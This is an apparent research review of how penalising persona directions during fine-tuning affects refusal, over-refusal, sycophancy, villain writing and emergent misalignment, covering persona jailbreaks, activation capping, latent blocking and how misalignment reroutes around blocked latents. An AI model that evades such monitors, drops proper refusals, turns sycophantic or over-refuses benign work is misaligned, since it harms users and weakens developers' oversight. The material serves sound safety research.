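The first column is encouraging, but the second shows that in Qwen2 the method would treat nearly half of these harmful prompts as harmless. The penalty would then discourage the model from refusing these requests, which it already handles badly.

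The study also has a little evidence from training. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples that weakened its refusals, its behaviour clearly changed, but its harmfulness projections on harmful requests and its refusal representation hardly did. A developer who monitored only these projections during fine-tuning might therefore miss a loss of proper refusals.

### Over-refusal that depends on the task

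Another possible route is to target wrongful refusal itself. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, looked for a wrongful-refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model ordinary tasks on sensitive text, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and compared the tasks it wrongly refused with those it completed. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests.

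Joad and colleagues made a similar comparison in Gemma and found a cosine of 0.10 or 0.39, depending on which prompts defined correct refusal. They did not steer along the direction for wrongful refusal. All 11 directions they steered along came from contrasting prompts the model should decline with harmless ones, so the trade-off those directions share does not rule out that a different kind of direction could be more selective.

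There may be no single direction for wrongful refusal. In Llama, refused and completed examples of the same task lay close together, and the small difference between them varied from task to task. On a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means perfectly separated ones, different tasks scored up to 0.45, while refused and completed examples within a task scored only 0.17. A direction averaged over many tasks would blur these task-specific differences.

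Maskey and colleagues compared two inference-time interventions, one that weakened refusal in general and one that adapted to the task.

| Intervention | Over-refusal | Correct refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| General | 55% → 25% | 65% → 20% |
| Adapted to the task | 55% → 0% | 65% → 30% |

The general intervention reduced over-refusal by 30 points but also reduced correct refusal by 45, a clear example of the second of the two errors. Adapting the intervention to the task eliminated over-refusal and preserved slightly more correct refusals, but the model still lost more than half of its correct refusals, which would be a serious loss in a deployed model.

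The evidence is also thin. These are single runs, and all 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from translation and sentiment analysis. The researchers later extended the data to twelve tasks and again found that refusals depended on the task. They also count any refusal of a benign task as an error, whatever the text contains, even when the model refuses to translate dangerous instructions. Many developers would want the model to refuse some of those requests.

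### Refusing for lack of knowledge

A model should also decline harmless questions when it does not know the answer. If this kind of refusal relies on the same direction as safety refusals, penalising over-caution could make the model invent answers.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four matched prompts to compare refusals based on missing knowledge with refusals based on safety. In a set, one prompt might ask for the phone number of an invented person, which the model cannot know, and another might ask for the number of a real person, whose privacy it should protect. Each of these prompts has a control that is as similar as possible in topic and wording but calls for an answer. Subtracting the control from its counterpart gives a direction for each kind of refusal.

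Son and colleagues found that the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals had a cosine between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models tested, at the layer where the two were most alike. In a simple model of a direction penalty, suppressing safety refusals at that layer would lower the projection for knowledge refusals by 70 to 79% as much as the projection for safety refusals. Joad and colleagues report mostly lower cosines between safety refusals and other kinds, perhaps partly because their prompts were not matched as Son and colleagues' were, and because Son and colleagues report the layer of greatest agreement.

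The overlap is also asymmetric, which cosine similarity cannot show. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from activations also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected by chance. This suggests that whatever marks safety refusals is mostly present in knowledge refusals too, so correcting over-caution about safety may be more likely to disrupt knowledge refusals than the reverse.

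Signals specific to each kind of refusal appear mainly in the last few layers. The shared direction in these layers favours words such as "sorry", and the difference between the two directions separates words about uncertainty from words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues infer that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. If so, a penalty in the last layers might change the reason the model gives without changing whether it refuses. The 11 directions in Gemma similarly changed the style of refusal more than its frequency.

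The steering results support part of this account. Adding either direction made the models refuse more of the control prompts. The effect was strong in Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. The researchers kept only prompts that every model had handled as intended, so the results cover clear cases and may not hold for borderline ones.

Preparing the models involved fine-tuning them on both kinds of refusal in turn. Teaching safety refusals first and knowledge refusals second substantially reduced general capability and the accuracy of factual answers, while the reverse order largely preserved both. This was ordinary fine-tuning with no restraint on any direction, but it shows that how much refusal training harms a model can depend on the order in which a developer teaches the refusals.

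### An emotional axis that moves refusal and sycophancy

Refusal can also change when a developer steers something that seems unrelated to it. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 27 emotions from a large set of labelled texts. They found two axes that organise these directions, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to activated). Steering along the arousal axis changed the emotional intensity of the text but hardly affected how positive it was.

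Changing the model's arousal also changed how often it refused. On two over-refusal benchmarks, lowering arousal to the bottom of the tested range raised refusals from 20% to 86% and from 8% to 86%. Raising arousal cut refusals of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Sycophancy, by contrast, rose and fell with arousal. Random directions had little effect on either behaviour, and the researchers found similar patterns in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

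Sun and colleagues suggest that vocabulary explains the link. Words that typically open a refusal, such as "sorry", occupy a different region of the emotional space from words that open a helpful answer, such as "sure". A shift in emotional tone makes one group of words more probable, and the rest of the answer follows from the opening. If so, the axis need not represent caution or harm, and the shift would affect both kinds of request about cleaning products in the same way.

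A developer who reduced sycophancy by making a model calmer might therefore make it refuse more harmless requests, and a sycophancy test would not reveal the extra refusals. These results come from inference-time steering, and the largest changes occurred at the greatest strengths, so they are better evidence of the direction of the risk in training than of its size. Tang and colleagues found that preventative steering also changed refusals, so a developer has reason to test refusals of both harmful and harmless requests even when the trait being restrained is unrelated to caution.

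## Writing villains and malicious intent

Penalising malice raises the same difficulty as penalising caution, because harmful and harmless requests can call for similar text. Suppose a novelist asks a model for a scene in which a swindler tells a widow, "Move your savings into my fund tonight, and don't mention it to your daughter." The line belongs in the scene, but if the model said it to a user who had asked where to put her own savings, it would be acting maliciously towards her. A developer who penalises an evil direction wants to stop the model from treating users this way while keeping its ability to depict malice for authors.

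### Why a projection may not tell them apart

Writing a villain differs from acting with malicious intent in who is speaking, who is listening and what the listener believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about lying. Actors and novelists knowingly say false things, but they expect their audience to recognise the fiction. A model playing a deceptive character may therefore have no deceptive intent for a detector to find.

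A projection on an evil direction does not directly measure whether malice is performed or aimed at a real user. The direction is usually found by contrasting two sets of answers, and the evil set comes from a model that a system prompt has told to be evil. All of those answers are performed on request, so the contrast does not separate the two kinds of malice.

Deception detectors already make this kind of mistake. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing probes on false statements that were not meant to deceive. Some prompts asked for sarcasm or for wrong answers only. Others had the model speak as a medieval peasant, or repeat a deceptive line as an actor rehearsing a scene. The probes often labelled these harmless answers deceptive. Gupta and colleagues did not test evil directions, but these could fail in the same way.

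Other directions also change with the character a model is playing. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes an experiment by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. The reading for the default assistant was high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, but the reading for phishing was high when the model played an evil persona. By analogy, a high reading on an evil direction may only mean that the model is currently playing an evil character.

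Fiction can still be harmful, however. In an example from *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), an ordinary model refused a malicious request, but a model fine-tuned on an evil character gave usable harmful content when the same request was framed to suit the character. Similarly, a scene in which the swindler writes a working phishing email would depict fraud and also give the reader an email they could use to commit it.

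A model playing a villain also has to stop when the user needs it to. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a method for testing whether models keep to their assigned roles, includes an undead king called Lord Malachar. He must stay contemptuous and reject every offer of friendship, but if the user says the safeword "lantern", the model should pause or soften the scene while staying lightly in character. A general penalty on malice might make Malachar less menacing without teaching the model to respond to the safeword.

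A second measurement could help to separate the cases. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoder latents to compare three kinds of output from Gemma-3-4B: ordinary assistant answers, answers in an assigned role, and stories. Latents for assistant-like habits, such as offering help or comforting the user, were active in 82% of assistant samples and 57% of role-play samples on average, but in at most about 2% of stories. Another latent, which the researchers link to immersion in a character or story, was active in 8% of assistant samples, at least 90% of samples for each role, and every user-requested story.

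A high evil reading would be more worrying alongside a low immersion reading if the immersion latents reliably indicated fiction, but they do not. One immersion latent was active in only about 20% of samples when the model continued a story opening without an explicit request for a story. A related latent became active in 23% of assistant samples in which the user expressed stress. The four roles were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog, so none was a villain.

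The experiment also shows how a restraint could damage fiction without affecting malice. When Danilov and colleagues subtracted the two immersion latents, characters became simpler and the text often began with an assistant's preamble. The model seemed to write as an assistant attempting a story instead of in the character's voice, as it had before.

### The toxic persona latent

If malicious characters and malice towards users share a representation, penalising one may weaken the other. The best-known evidence that they do comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), an OpenAI study of the internal changes behind emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples of either insecure code or wrong advice on a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. The resulting models gave malicious answers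 to unrelated questions.

The researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations, using text from its pretraining data. For each latent, they measured how much its average activation on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning, and kept 1,000 candidates with large increases. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The latent that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they called the "toxic persona" latent, had ranked tenth by increase in activation.

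The latent is named after the texts that activate it most. In pretraining documents, these were usually toxic speech, including quotations, by what the paper calls "morally questionable characters". In chat data, it activated strongly on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to adopt a persona. The common description of it as a latent for quotations from such characters is therefore accurate but incomplete.

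Adding the toxic persona latent's direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and its answers read like those of a comically evil character. Subtracting the direction suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The effect was fairly specific, because adding the direction produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors. A latent for sarcasm and satire did produce more factual errors. The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning of misalignment, since its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

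Several of the other nine latents respond to fiction or narrative. The researchers labelled one "sarcasm in fiction", another "conflict in fiction" and a third "misc. fiction/narration". A fourth activates on understatement in fictional narratives. All ten were more similar to one another than random latents are, but not similar enough to count as a single concept.

These results make a shared representation plausible, because a latent that responds to what bad characters say can also make an assistant behave badly towards its users. The evidence has gaps, though, since the texts that activate a latent most strongly are only part of what it responds to, and a morally questionable character need not be fictional. More importantly, although steering shows that the latent can cause malice, it doesn't show that GPT-4o needs the latent to write a convincing villain.

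The researchers could have tested this by subtracting the latent while the model wrote fiction, but they report no such test. Their 44 questions fall into eight categories, including health, unethical advice, power-seeking and vulnerable users. None of these is fiction, so a model's score would not drop if it could no longer write the swindler's line.

Wang and colleagues also reduced misalignment without restraining any direction. They took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. They did not check how this affected the model's writing of villains either.

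### Directions built from stories about a character

Another way to look for a shared representation is to extract a direction from text about an evil character and test whether it changes an assistant's behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* did this because its base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, could not follow system prompts. The researchers described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue a hypothetical situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. The evil direction from these continuations also steered the finished assistant.

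They then compared three formats in the base model OLMo-3-7B: dialogue, narration and descriptions of Alex. Without steering, evil scores were below 2 out of 100 in every format. The direction extracted from narration raised them by 25.5 points in dialogue, 7.7 in descriptions and 5.8 in narration. The narration direction had its largest effect on dialogue, which is worrying for a developer who hopes to penalise malicious conversation without affecting stories.

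The link between base model and assistant was weaker in a second model, Apertus-8B, where evil directions extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the finished assistant. All three formats describe or voice a character, so the comparison does not include a model acting maliciously towards a real user.

These directions may also cover some kinds of villain better than others. The researchers sorted the evil continuations by four motives from psychology: harm as a means to an end, harm for pleasure, harm in the name of an ideal, and retaliation for wounded pride. The last two were rare, partly because of the prompts used to extract the directions. A penalty on such a direction might therefore weaken the model's portrayal of a sadist or a swindler more than its portrayal of a zealot who believes he is doing good. A test that used only one kind of villain could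 easily miss this difference.

### How well finished models play villains

Models already find villains harder to play than heroes. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, measured the difference with a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. They drew 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 characters at each of four moral levels. Each prompt told the model that it was an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and the scene. A judge model then looked for speech, thoughts or actions that did not fit the character, and deducted 1 to 5 points for each according to its severity. The score is

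*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the total of the deductions, *D*ₘ is the largest single deduction and *T* is the number of times the character speaks.

In one scene, Maeve, a manipulative queen, tries to talk her way into a rival's tower. When GLM-4.6 wrote the scene, the judge deducted 4 points for a reckless provocation. When Claude Opus 4.1 wrote it with reasoning on, the judge deducted 5 points for giving away vital information and 3 for snarling with rage. If Maeve had spoken five times in each version, GLM's would score 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.75 = 3.35 and Claude's would score 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25.

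The bonus for speaking compensates for the extra chances to make a mistake in a long dialogue, but it could also bias the scores. Six or seven extra turns are worth about 1 point, so a model that said less when playing villains would score lower even if it made the same mistakes.

| Level | Characters | Mean score | Fall from previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 | – |
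| 2 | Flawed but good | 3.14 | 0.07 |
| 3 | Egoists, who are self-serving but not necessarily malevolent | 2.71 | 0.43 |
| 4 | Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 | 0.09 |

Only the fall at egoists is large enough to be convincing, although Yi and colleagues describe a steady decline. If characters at the same level differed with a standard deviation of just half a point, the difference between two levels would have a 95% interval of about ±0.10. The falls of 0.07 and 0.09 could then be due to the choice of characters.

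The largest fall came at egoists, who put themselves first but need not wish anyone harm. A problem specific to malice should have produced the largest fall at villains. Self-interest and manipulation may be harder for these models to portray than cruelty. A swindler character needs both, so a developer who penalises persona directions and then tests only portrayals of cruelty could miss the loss of these abilities.

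An analysis by trait partly supports this. Villains described as hypocritical, deceitful or selfish received average penalties of 3.52 to 3.55, compared with 3.33 for cruel ones. But loyal villains had a higher average, 3.74, and loyal paragons had 3.43, so trouble with antisocial traits cannot explain why loyalty is hard to play.

In the scene with Maeve, Claude replaced a battle of wits with insults, shouting and physical threats. The same change would make the novelist's swindler useless, because he has to charm the widow, not threaten her. A judge that rated only how evil the text was might still give the shouting match a high score, so an ordinary trait expression score could miss the damage.

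The researchers attribute the decline to safety training. They note that models near the top of a general chat ranking can play villains badly, and that Claude models, which they describe as strongly aligned, do especially badly. Among 18 models and variants, GLM-4.6 had the highest villain score (2.96), Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th (2.48), and Qwen3-Max came last (2.33). Reasoning and changes to the prompt's grammatical person made almost no difference to how well models played villains.

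But the study compares finished models that differ in data, size and training, and it does not measure how strongly developers aligned each one. Villains may also be harder to write for reasons unrelated to safety, since a schemer must hide his aims while pursuing them. Comparing one model before and after safety training would give stronger evidence. It still would not show the effect of penalising a particular direction, and nothing in the study suggests that these developers penalised one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not describe current ones.

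### The Assistant Axis and activation capping

A developer might keep the model close to its usual assistant manner instead of targeting evil. Lu and colleagues tested this at inference time with the Assistant Axis, their direction for how assistant-like a model is. They derived the axis from 275 roles. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to produce 1,200 answers, and used only those that a judge model rated as fully adopting the role.

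To check that this direction mattered, they also looked for the main way in which the roles differed, without labelling any role as the assistant. The result was similar to the Assistant Axis in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with cosines above 0.71 at the middle layer. Consultants and reviewers lay towards the assistant end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters towards the other. In Qwen, the traits furthest from the assistant included dramatic, subversive and enigmatic, which novelists often want in a character.

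Capping sets a minimum reading on this axis and raises any lower reading to it. The researchers compared four minimums and chose one near the average reading for default answers. When the model moves too far from its ordinary manner during role-play, the cap therefore pulls it back to roughly that manner.

The safety test used 1,100 jailbreaks, each pairing a harmful question with a persona likely to comply. Without capping, the jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without a persona. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama.

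Lu and colleagues report that this came without a loss of capability on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

Some capping settings slightly improved a few scores, but the result is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best setting partly for preserving performance on these benchmarks. They also summed the percentage changes when comparing settings, so a gain on one benchmark can offset a loss on another. None of the four benchmarks measures the quality of fiction.

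Other results in the same study suggest that capping could make fiction worse. The researchers grouped users' messages by meaning and looked for the groups followed by the least assistant-like answers. Messages in one such group asked for a specific authorial voice, such as a rougher, more ironic text. Capping would tend to affect the answers to these requests. Requests to edit and refine text kept the model near its default, as did most conversations about writing, so the risk is greatest when the model has to write in a particular voice.

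The axis also does not measure malice. In Qwen, the angel and demon roles lay about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gave more harmful answers. The researchers also had the model answer an unrelated question in various roles, then asked it a harmful one. The first answer's position on the axis correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers to the second question, which accounts for only 15 to 27% of the variance. A cap based on this position would restrain the angel about as much as the demon. A penalty on an evil direction should interfere less with the angel.

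The safety test could count a loss of characterisation as a success. One jailbreak asked Llama to speak as an author who wants to subjugate women. Without steering, the model proposed laws that would do so. When steered towards the assistant end of the axis, it recommended education and training to help women. That answer is better for a user who wants real policies, but in a novel the character would have lost the beliefs that define him.

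Capping had a similar effect when Qwen played an information broker who helps clients trade illegally on secret information. The capped model still accepted the role, but when asked for illegal help, it refused or suggested ethical alternatives. A model capped in the same way might write the novelist's swindler as someone who gives the widow honest advice, such as to consult her daughter and a qualified accountant.

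These examples come from conversations designed to obtain harmful information, so they do not show how often capping spoils requested fiction. The capping was also applied at inference time, and training a model to stay near the assistant end might affect fiction differently.

### No direct test of villain writing

A limited search found no study that penalises an evil direction during training and then scores how well the model writes villains. The simple model from earlier gives a rough idea of the likely effect. Suppose the swindler's speech needs a reading of 4 on the evil direction, while ordinary financial advice needs 0.2. A penalty on the projection itself with λ = 4 would lower these readings to 0.8 and 0.04. The reading would fall by 3.2 for the speech and only 0.16 for the advice, so the penalty would do the most damage to passages that need the most malice.

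A penalty on the change from the original model should be safer. If the original also had a reading of 4 on the swindler's speech, the new model could keep that reading without penalty. The penalty would still discourage an increase from 0.2 to 4 on financial advice. But fiction, like warmth and refusal, is still at risk if the fine-tuning data contain no examples of it. A developer could add villain scenes written by the original model to the training data, although this too is untested.

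Moral RolePlay could supply the characters for a direct test. The researcher would fine-tune the same model with and without the penalty, then compare how well each version plays paragons and villains. If the penalised version scored 0.4 points lower on villains and 0.1 lower on paragons, about 0.3 points of the loss would be specific to villains, and the rest would reflect a general decline in role-play. The judge should score manipulation separately from aggression, since a model can lose the ability to portray one and still portray the other.

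The researcher should also interrupt some of the scenes. For example, while the swindler is charming the widow, the user might step out of the story and ask where to put their own savings. A model that keeps the swindler convincing and then gives the user honest advice has preserved the distinction the developer cares about, between writing a deceptive character and deceiving the user.

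## What a direction penalty in the loss costs

Researchers have tested the penalty that looked safer for villain scenes, which acts only when training moves a model away from its starting level along the persona direction. These tests give the most direct evidence on the side effects of direction regularisation, and the reported effects are mostly small. But the fine-tuning tasks were narrow, mainly giving bad advice and continuing number sequences, and the researchers did not score warmth or the quality of fiction.

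### Penalising only the change

In the worked example from earlier, with λ = 4 and a cosine of 0.6, the plain penalty lowers the unwanted reading from 2 to 0.4 and takes 0.96 off the wanted one. If the original model's reading was 1.5, an anchored penalty replaces (*v·h*)² with (*v·h* − 1.5)², so the reading settles at

*v·h* = (2 + 4 × 1.5)/(1 + 4) = 1.6

The unwanted reading falls by 0.4 instead of 1.6, and the wanted reading by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

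A one-sided penalty uses the same anchor but is zero whenever the reading is below 1.5. A banded penalty is zero within a tolerated range, say 1.3 to 1.7, and outside that range it grows with the distance to the nearest edge. The table compares the penalties on two sets of training data, one that would raise the reading to 2 and one that would lower it to 1.

| Penalty | Data that raise *v* to 2: final reading | Effect on *w* | Data that lower *v* to 1: final reading | Effect on *w* |
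|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.40 | −0.96 | 0.20 | −0.48 |
| Anchored, two-sided | 1.60 | −0.24 | 1.40 | +0.24 |
| Anchored, one-sided | 1.60 | −0.24 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Banded | 1.76 | −0.14 | 1.24 | +0.14 |

Data that lower the reading might be examples of honest disagreement. The one-sided penalty lets the model learn fully from them, while the two-sided and banded penalties cancel part of the improvement.

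Anchoring causes less loss of legitimate behaviour mainly because it removes less of the persona direction. A model that is already too sycophantic needs a lower anchor. With an anchor of 0.5, the unwanted reading settles at 0.8 and the wanted reading falls by 0.72, three times as much as before.

### Choosing which latents to block

Ustaomeroglu and Qu need two models and a sparse autoencoder to choose the 20 latents for BLOCK-EM, their one-sided penalty. The models are the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a copy that became misaligned through training on wrong financial advice. The autoencoder has about 131,000 latents for the activations at layer 20 of 32.

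The researchers measured each latent's average activation in the original model and the copy on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment. They kept the 250 latents whose activation had risen most and the 250 whose activation had fallen most. They then steered with each latent at a fixed strength to see whether it caused misalignment in the original model and whether reversing it reduced misalignment in the copy. This left at most 80 latents. Finally, they steered with each of these at a range of strengths and recorded its effect at the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to at most 10%. For the main experiments, they kept the 20 latents that reduced misalignment in the copy the most.

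The steering tests matter because a latent can change during fine-tuning without causing misalignment. When the researchers skipped these tests and penalised the 20 latents that changed most, misalignment fell by much less. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce it at all, though random latents may hardly change during fine-tuning, which would leave the penalty little to counteract. The penalty was also considerably less effective when the researchers randomly swapped which latents it treated as rising with misalignment and which as falling.

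This selection doesn't check whether the model also uses a latent for legitimate behaviour. The limit on incoherence guards against garbled text, but a latent that also supported warm replies or a villain's dialogue would pass it.

### What blocking cost

With the 20 latents fixed, the researchers fine-tuned the original model for one pass through 5,900 examples from a single domain. The seven domains were bad advice on finance, health, careers, law, education and cars, and code with deliberate security flaws. Two judge models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, scored the results on 29 prompts that the researchers had not used to choose the latents. The finance figures average three random seeds. The averages across domains cover six of the seven domains and use two seeds.

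At λ = 13,000, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across the six domains. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points. Adherence to the fine-tuning task fell by a relative 4.14%, which would lower a score of 80% to about 77%. Separate runs on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, each with its own latents, showed the same broad pattern.

In the finance runs, incoherence increased with the strength of the penalty. At λ = 1,000, misalignment fell from 40% to 21% with almost no added incoherence. At the strongest setting, λ = 100,000, misalignment fell to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent.

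These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. In a single run, each of the 29 prompts accounts for 3.4 points. The error bars show how much results vary between domains, but every domain uses the same 29 prompts. A larger set of 42 latents appeared to do even better, but the paper reports its gain in task adherence as 40% in one place and 25% in another. The adherence scores may also be noisy, since it is not obvious why restraining misalignment would make a model so much better at giving bad advice.

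The choice of task limits the evidence more than the noise does. The model was supposed to give bad advice, and in the finance runs the judges gave higher adherence scores to answers that were more wrong. As in Nadaf's experiment, the task conflicts with the restraint, so this is a demanding test of learning. But a model that reliably gives bad financial advice may still have lost its warmth or its ability to write a convincing swindler or follow ordinary instructions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured misalignment, incoherence, refusals and performance on the bad-advice task, but used no general benchmark such as MMLU or IFEval.

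Refusals stayed rare, so the model was not avoiding misalignment by declining to answer. This is little evidence about over-refusal, because the prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour and were not harmless requests that look harmful.

The scoring could even count a loss of legitimate behaviour as an improvement. Some of the 29 prompts ask for creative writing, and the judges rate how harmful or deceptive each answer is, so a story could score better because its villain had become less menacing. The judges also count satirical or absurd answers as incoherent, so part of the measured incoherence could be a change of style rather than broken text.

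### Freezing the later layers

Ustaomeroglu and Qu largely avoided the added incoherence by training only the first 20 layers. A penalty on the activations at layer 20 affects only the weights up to that layer, because later layers don't influence those activations. When all layers are trained, layers 21 to 32 adapt to the bad-advice data alone and may learn to undo the penalty's effect. With those layers frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed close to its no-penalty level even at λ = 50,000. Neither the task loss nor adherence got worse.

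The text may have stayed coherent because the frozen layers remain suited to activations like the original model's. Freezing could still hurt performance on a task that requires changes in the later layers, but giving bad advice evidently does not require them.

Applying the penalty at the last layer instead worked much less well. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the last layer's autoencoder came from the base model and not the instruction-tuned one.

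### How misalignment returns

When training continued for several epochs, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. At λ = 3,000 it reached about 32% after two epochs, compared with 40% in a one-epoch run without the penalty. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 latents were still constrained. Training had produced the misalignment by bypassing them, much as it did when Chen and colleagues penalised changes in a projection.

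Rerouting can take time. Suppose the model fits the bad-advice data when *x* + 0.2*y* = 1, where *x* is the shift along the blocked direction and *y* is the shift along another direction with a fifth of the influence. Without a penalty, training mostly uses *x* and ends near *x* = 0.96 and *y* = 0.19. If the penalty holds *x* at zero, *y* has to reach 5. The error also shrinks 26 times more slowly, because its rate depends on the sum of the squared influences, which is 1² + 0.2² = 1.04 with both directions available and 0.2² = 0.04 with only the second. A short run would end before *y* had grown much, so the penalty would look completely effective.

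The new route can also weaken wanted traits. If a wanted trait has a cosine of −0.1 with the second direction, a shift of 5 along that direction lowers the trait's reading by 0.5, compared with about 0.02 without the penalty.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried to find out how misalignment had returned despite the penalty. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations at layer 20 well, which makes it less likely that the latents had changed meaning during training. Misalignment also returned when the later layers were frozen, which is evidence against those layers having bypassed the penalty. They then replaced the misaligned model's layer 20 activation with the original model's for every token it generated. Misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, so the signal that causes it must already be present by layer 20. But the replacement also discards everything else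 that fine-tuning had changed in that activation, so the test shows roughly where the signal is but doesn't identify its direction.

When the researchers repeated the selection procedure on this model, they found 20 promising latents at layer 20. They scored each latent by adding the misalignment it could cause in the original model to the misalignment it could remove from a misaligned one. The new latents averaged 14%, compared with 24% for the first set. When they penalised a combined set of 100 latents, misalignment stayed consistently lower over several epochs.

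Across 15 alternative sets of latents, the larger ones generally reduced task adherence as well as misalignment, and a strong penalty on a large set could destabilise training. Under the simple model, each added direction may also overlap with warmth or fiction. Enlarging the set leaves fewer ways for misalignment to emerge during longer training, but it restrains more of the model's ordinary behaviour.

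### Corridor regularisation

The loss of legitimate behaviour is easier to see on a task unrelated to the trait. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a banded penalty on such a task in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*. They study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mention it. A system prompt gives a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and the teacher writes sequences of numbers. The researchers remove any visible traces of the trait from the sequences and fine-tune a student model on them. The student may then name owls more often when asked about animals. In the malicious version, the prompt makes the teacher misaligned, and the student may give malicious answers to open questions.

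The penalty relies on a fixed set of questions with candidate answers, some typical of the trait and some neutral. Let ℓ be the list of log-probabilities per token that the student assigns to these answers, and ℓ₀ the original model's list. The researchers compare the original model's log-probabilities under prompts that induce the trait and under neutral prompts. From the difference, they derive a list of weights *p* that combines the log-probabilities into a single reading. The drift from the original model is

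δ = *p*·(ℓ − ℓ₀)

and training minimises

task loss + λ[max(0, δ − τ)² + max(0, −τ − δ)²]

The penalty is zero while the drift stays within τ of zero, a band called the corridor. Liu and colleagues set τ to one standard error of the original reading, based on how much the questions' contributions to it vary. If those contributions had a standard deviation of 0.5 over 25 questions, τ would be 0.1. A drift of 0.05 would then add nothing to the loss, and a drift of 0.3 would add λ × 0.04. In the main runs, λ was 0.05 and the researchers updated the reading every five training steps.

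*p* is measured from output probabilities rather than hidden activations, so it is not strictly a persona direction. The penalty still tests the same idea, because it constrains one trait-related quantity and leaves the rest of the model unconstrained.

The main comparison uses malicious responses in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of three training seeds, a judge model assessed 20 answers to each of eight questions. The researchers also tested KL regularisation at five strengths.

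| Method | Malicious answers | Accuracy on number sequences | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.55% | 99.87% | – |
| Corridor regularisation | 6.45% | 99.88% | 0.0 points |
| KL, λ = 0.5 | 26.29% | 99.16% | −0.7 points |
| KL, λ = 1 | 20.06% | 96.36% | −3.5 points |
| KL, λ = 1.5 | 13.58% | 93.38% | −6.5 points |
| KL, λ = 2 | 9.87% | 91.11% | −8.8 points |
| KL, λ = 5 | 3.57% | 87.55% | −12.3 points |

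Corridor regularisation cut the rate of malicious answers by more than three-quarters, to 6.45%, without lowering accuracy. KL regularisation at λ = 2 left a slightly higher rate, 9.87%, and lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. Interpolating between the last two rows suggests that KL would lose about 10.7 points of accuracy to match the corridor's malicious rate. The difference between the two malicious rates could be chance, because both have a standard deviation of about 5 points across seeds. KL's effect on accuracy is much clearer, because the loss grows steadily with the strength of the penalty.

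### Why a narrow constraint can cost less

KL regularisation limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. Suppose training on a task would move a model 0.5 along the trait direction, and the task requires a shift of 3 along unrelated directions. An anchored penalty on the trait direction alone, with λ = 4, reduces the 0.5 to 0.1 and leaves the 3 intact. A penalty of the same strength on every direction suppresses the trait equally, but it also reduces the 3 to 0.6, removing 80% of the shift the task requires.

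The calculation is only an analogy, since a KL penalty does not act on activations. But the underlying problem is the same, because the student cannot learn to write the teacher's number sequences without changing its outputs.

A narrow penalty has an advantage only if the task does not need the penalised direction. Continuing number sequences does not require malice, but giving harmful advice may. This could also explain why the corridor held through ten epochs of training while the blocked latents failed after two. Data that reward bad advice keep pushing training towards another route, and number sequences probably push less. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might still get round a fixed reading.

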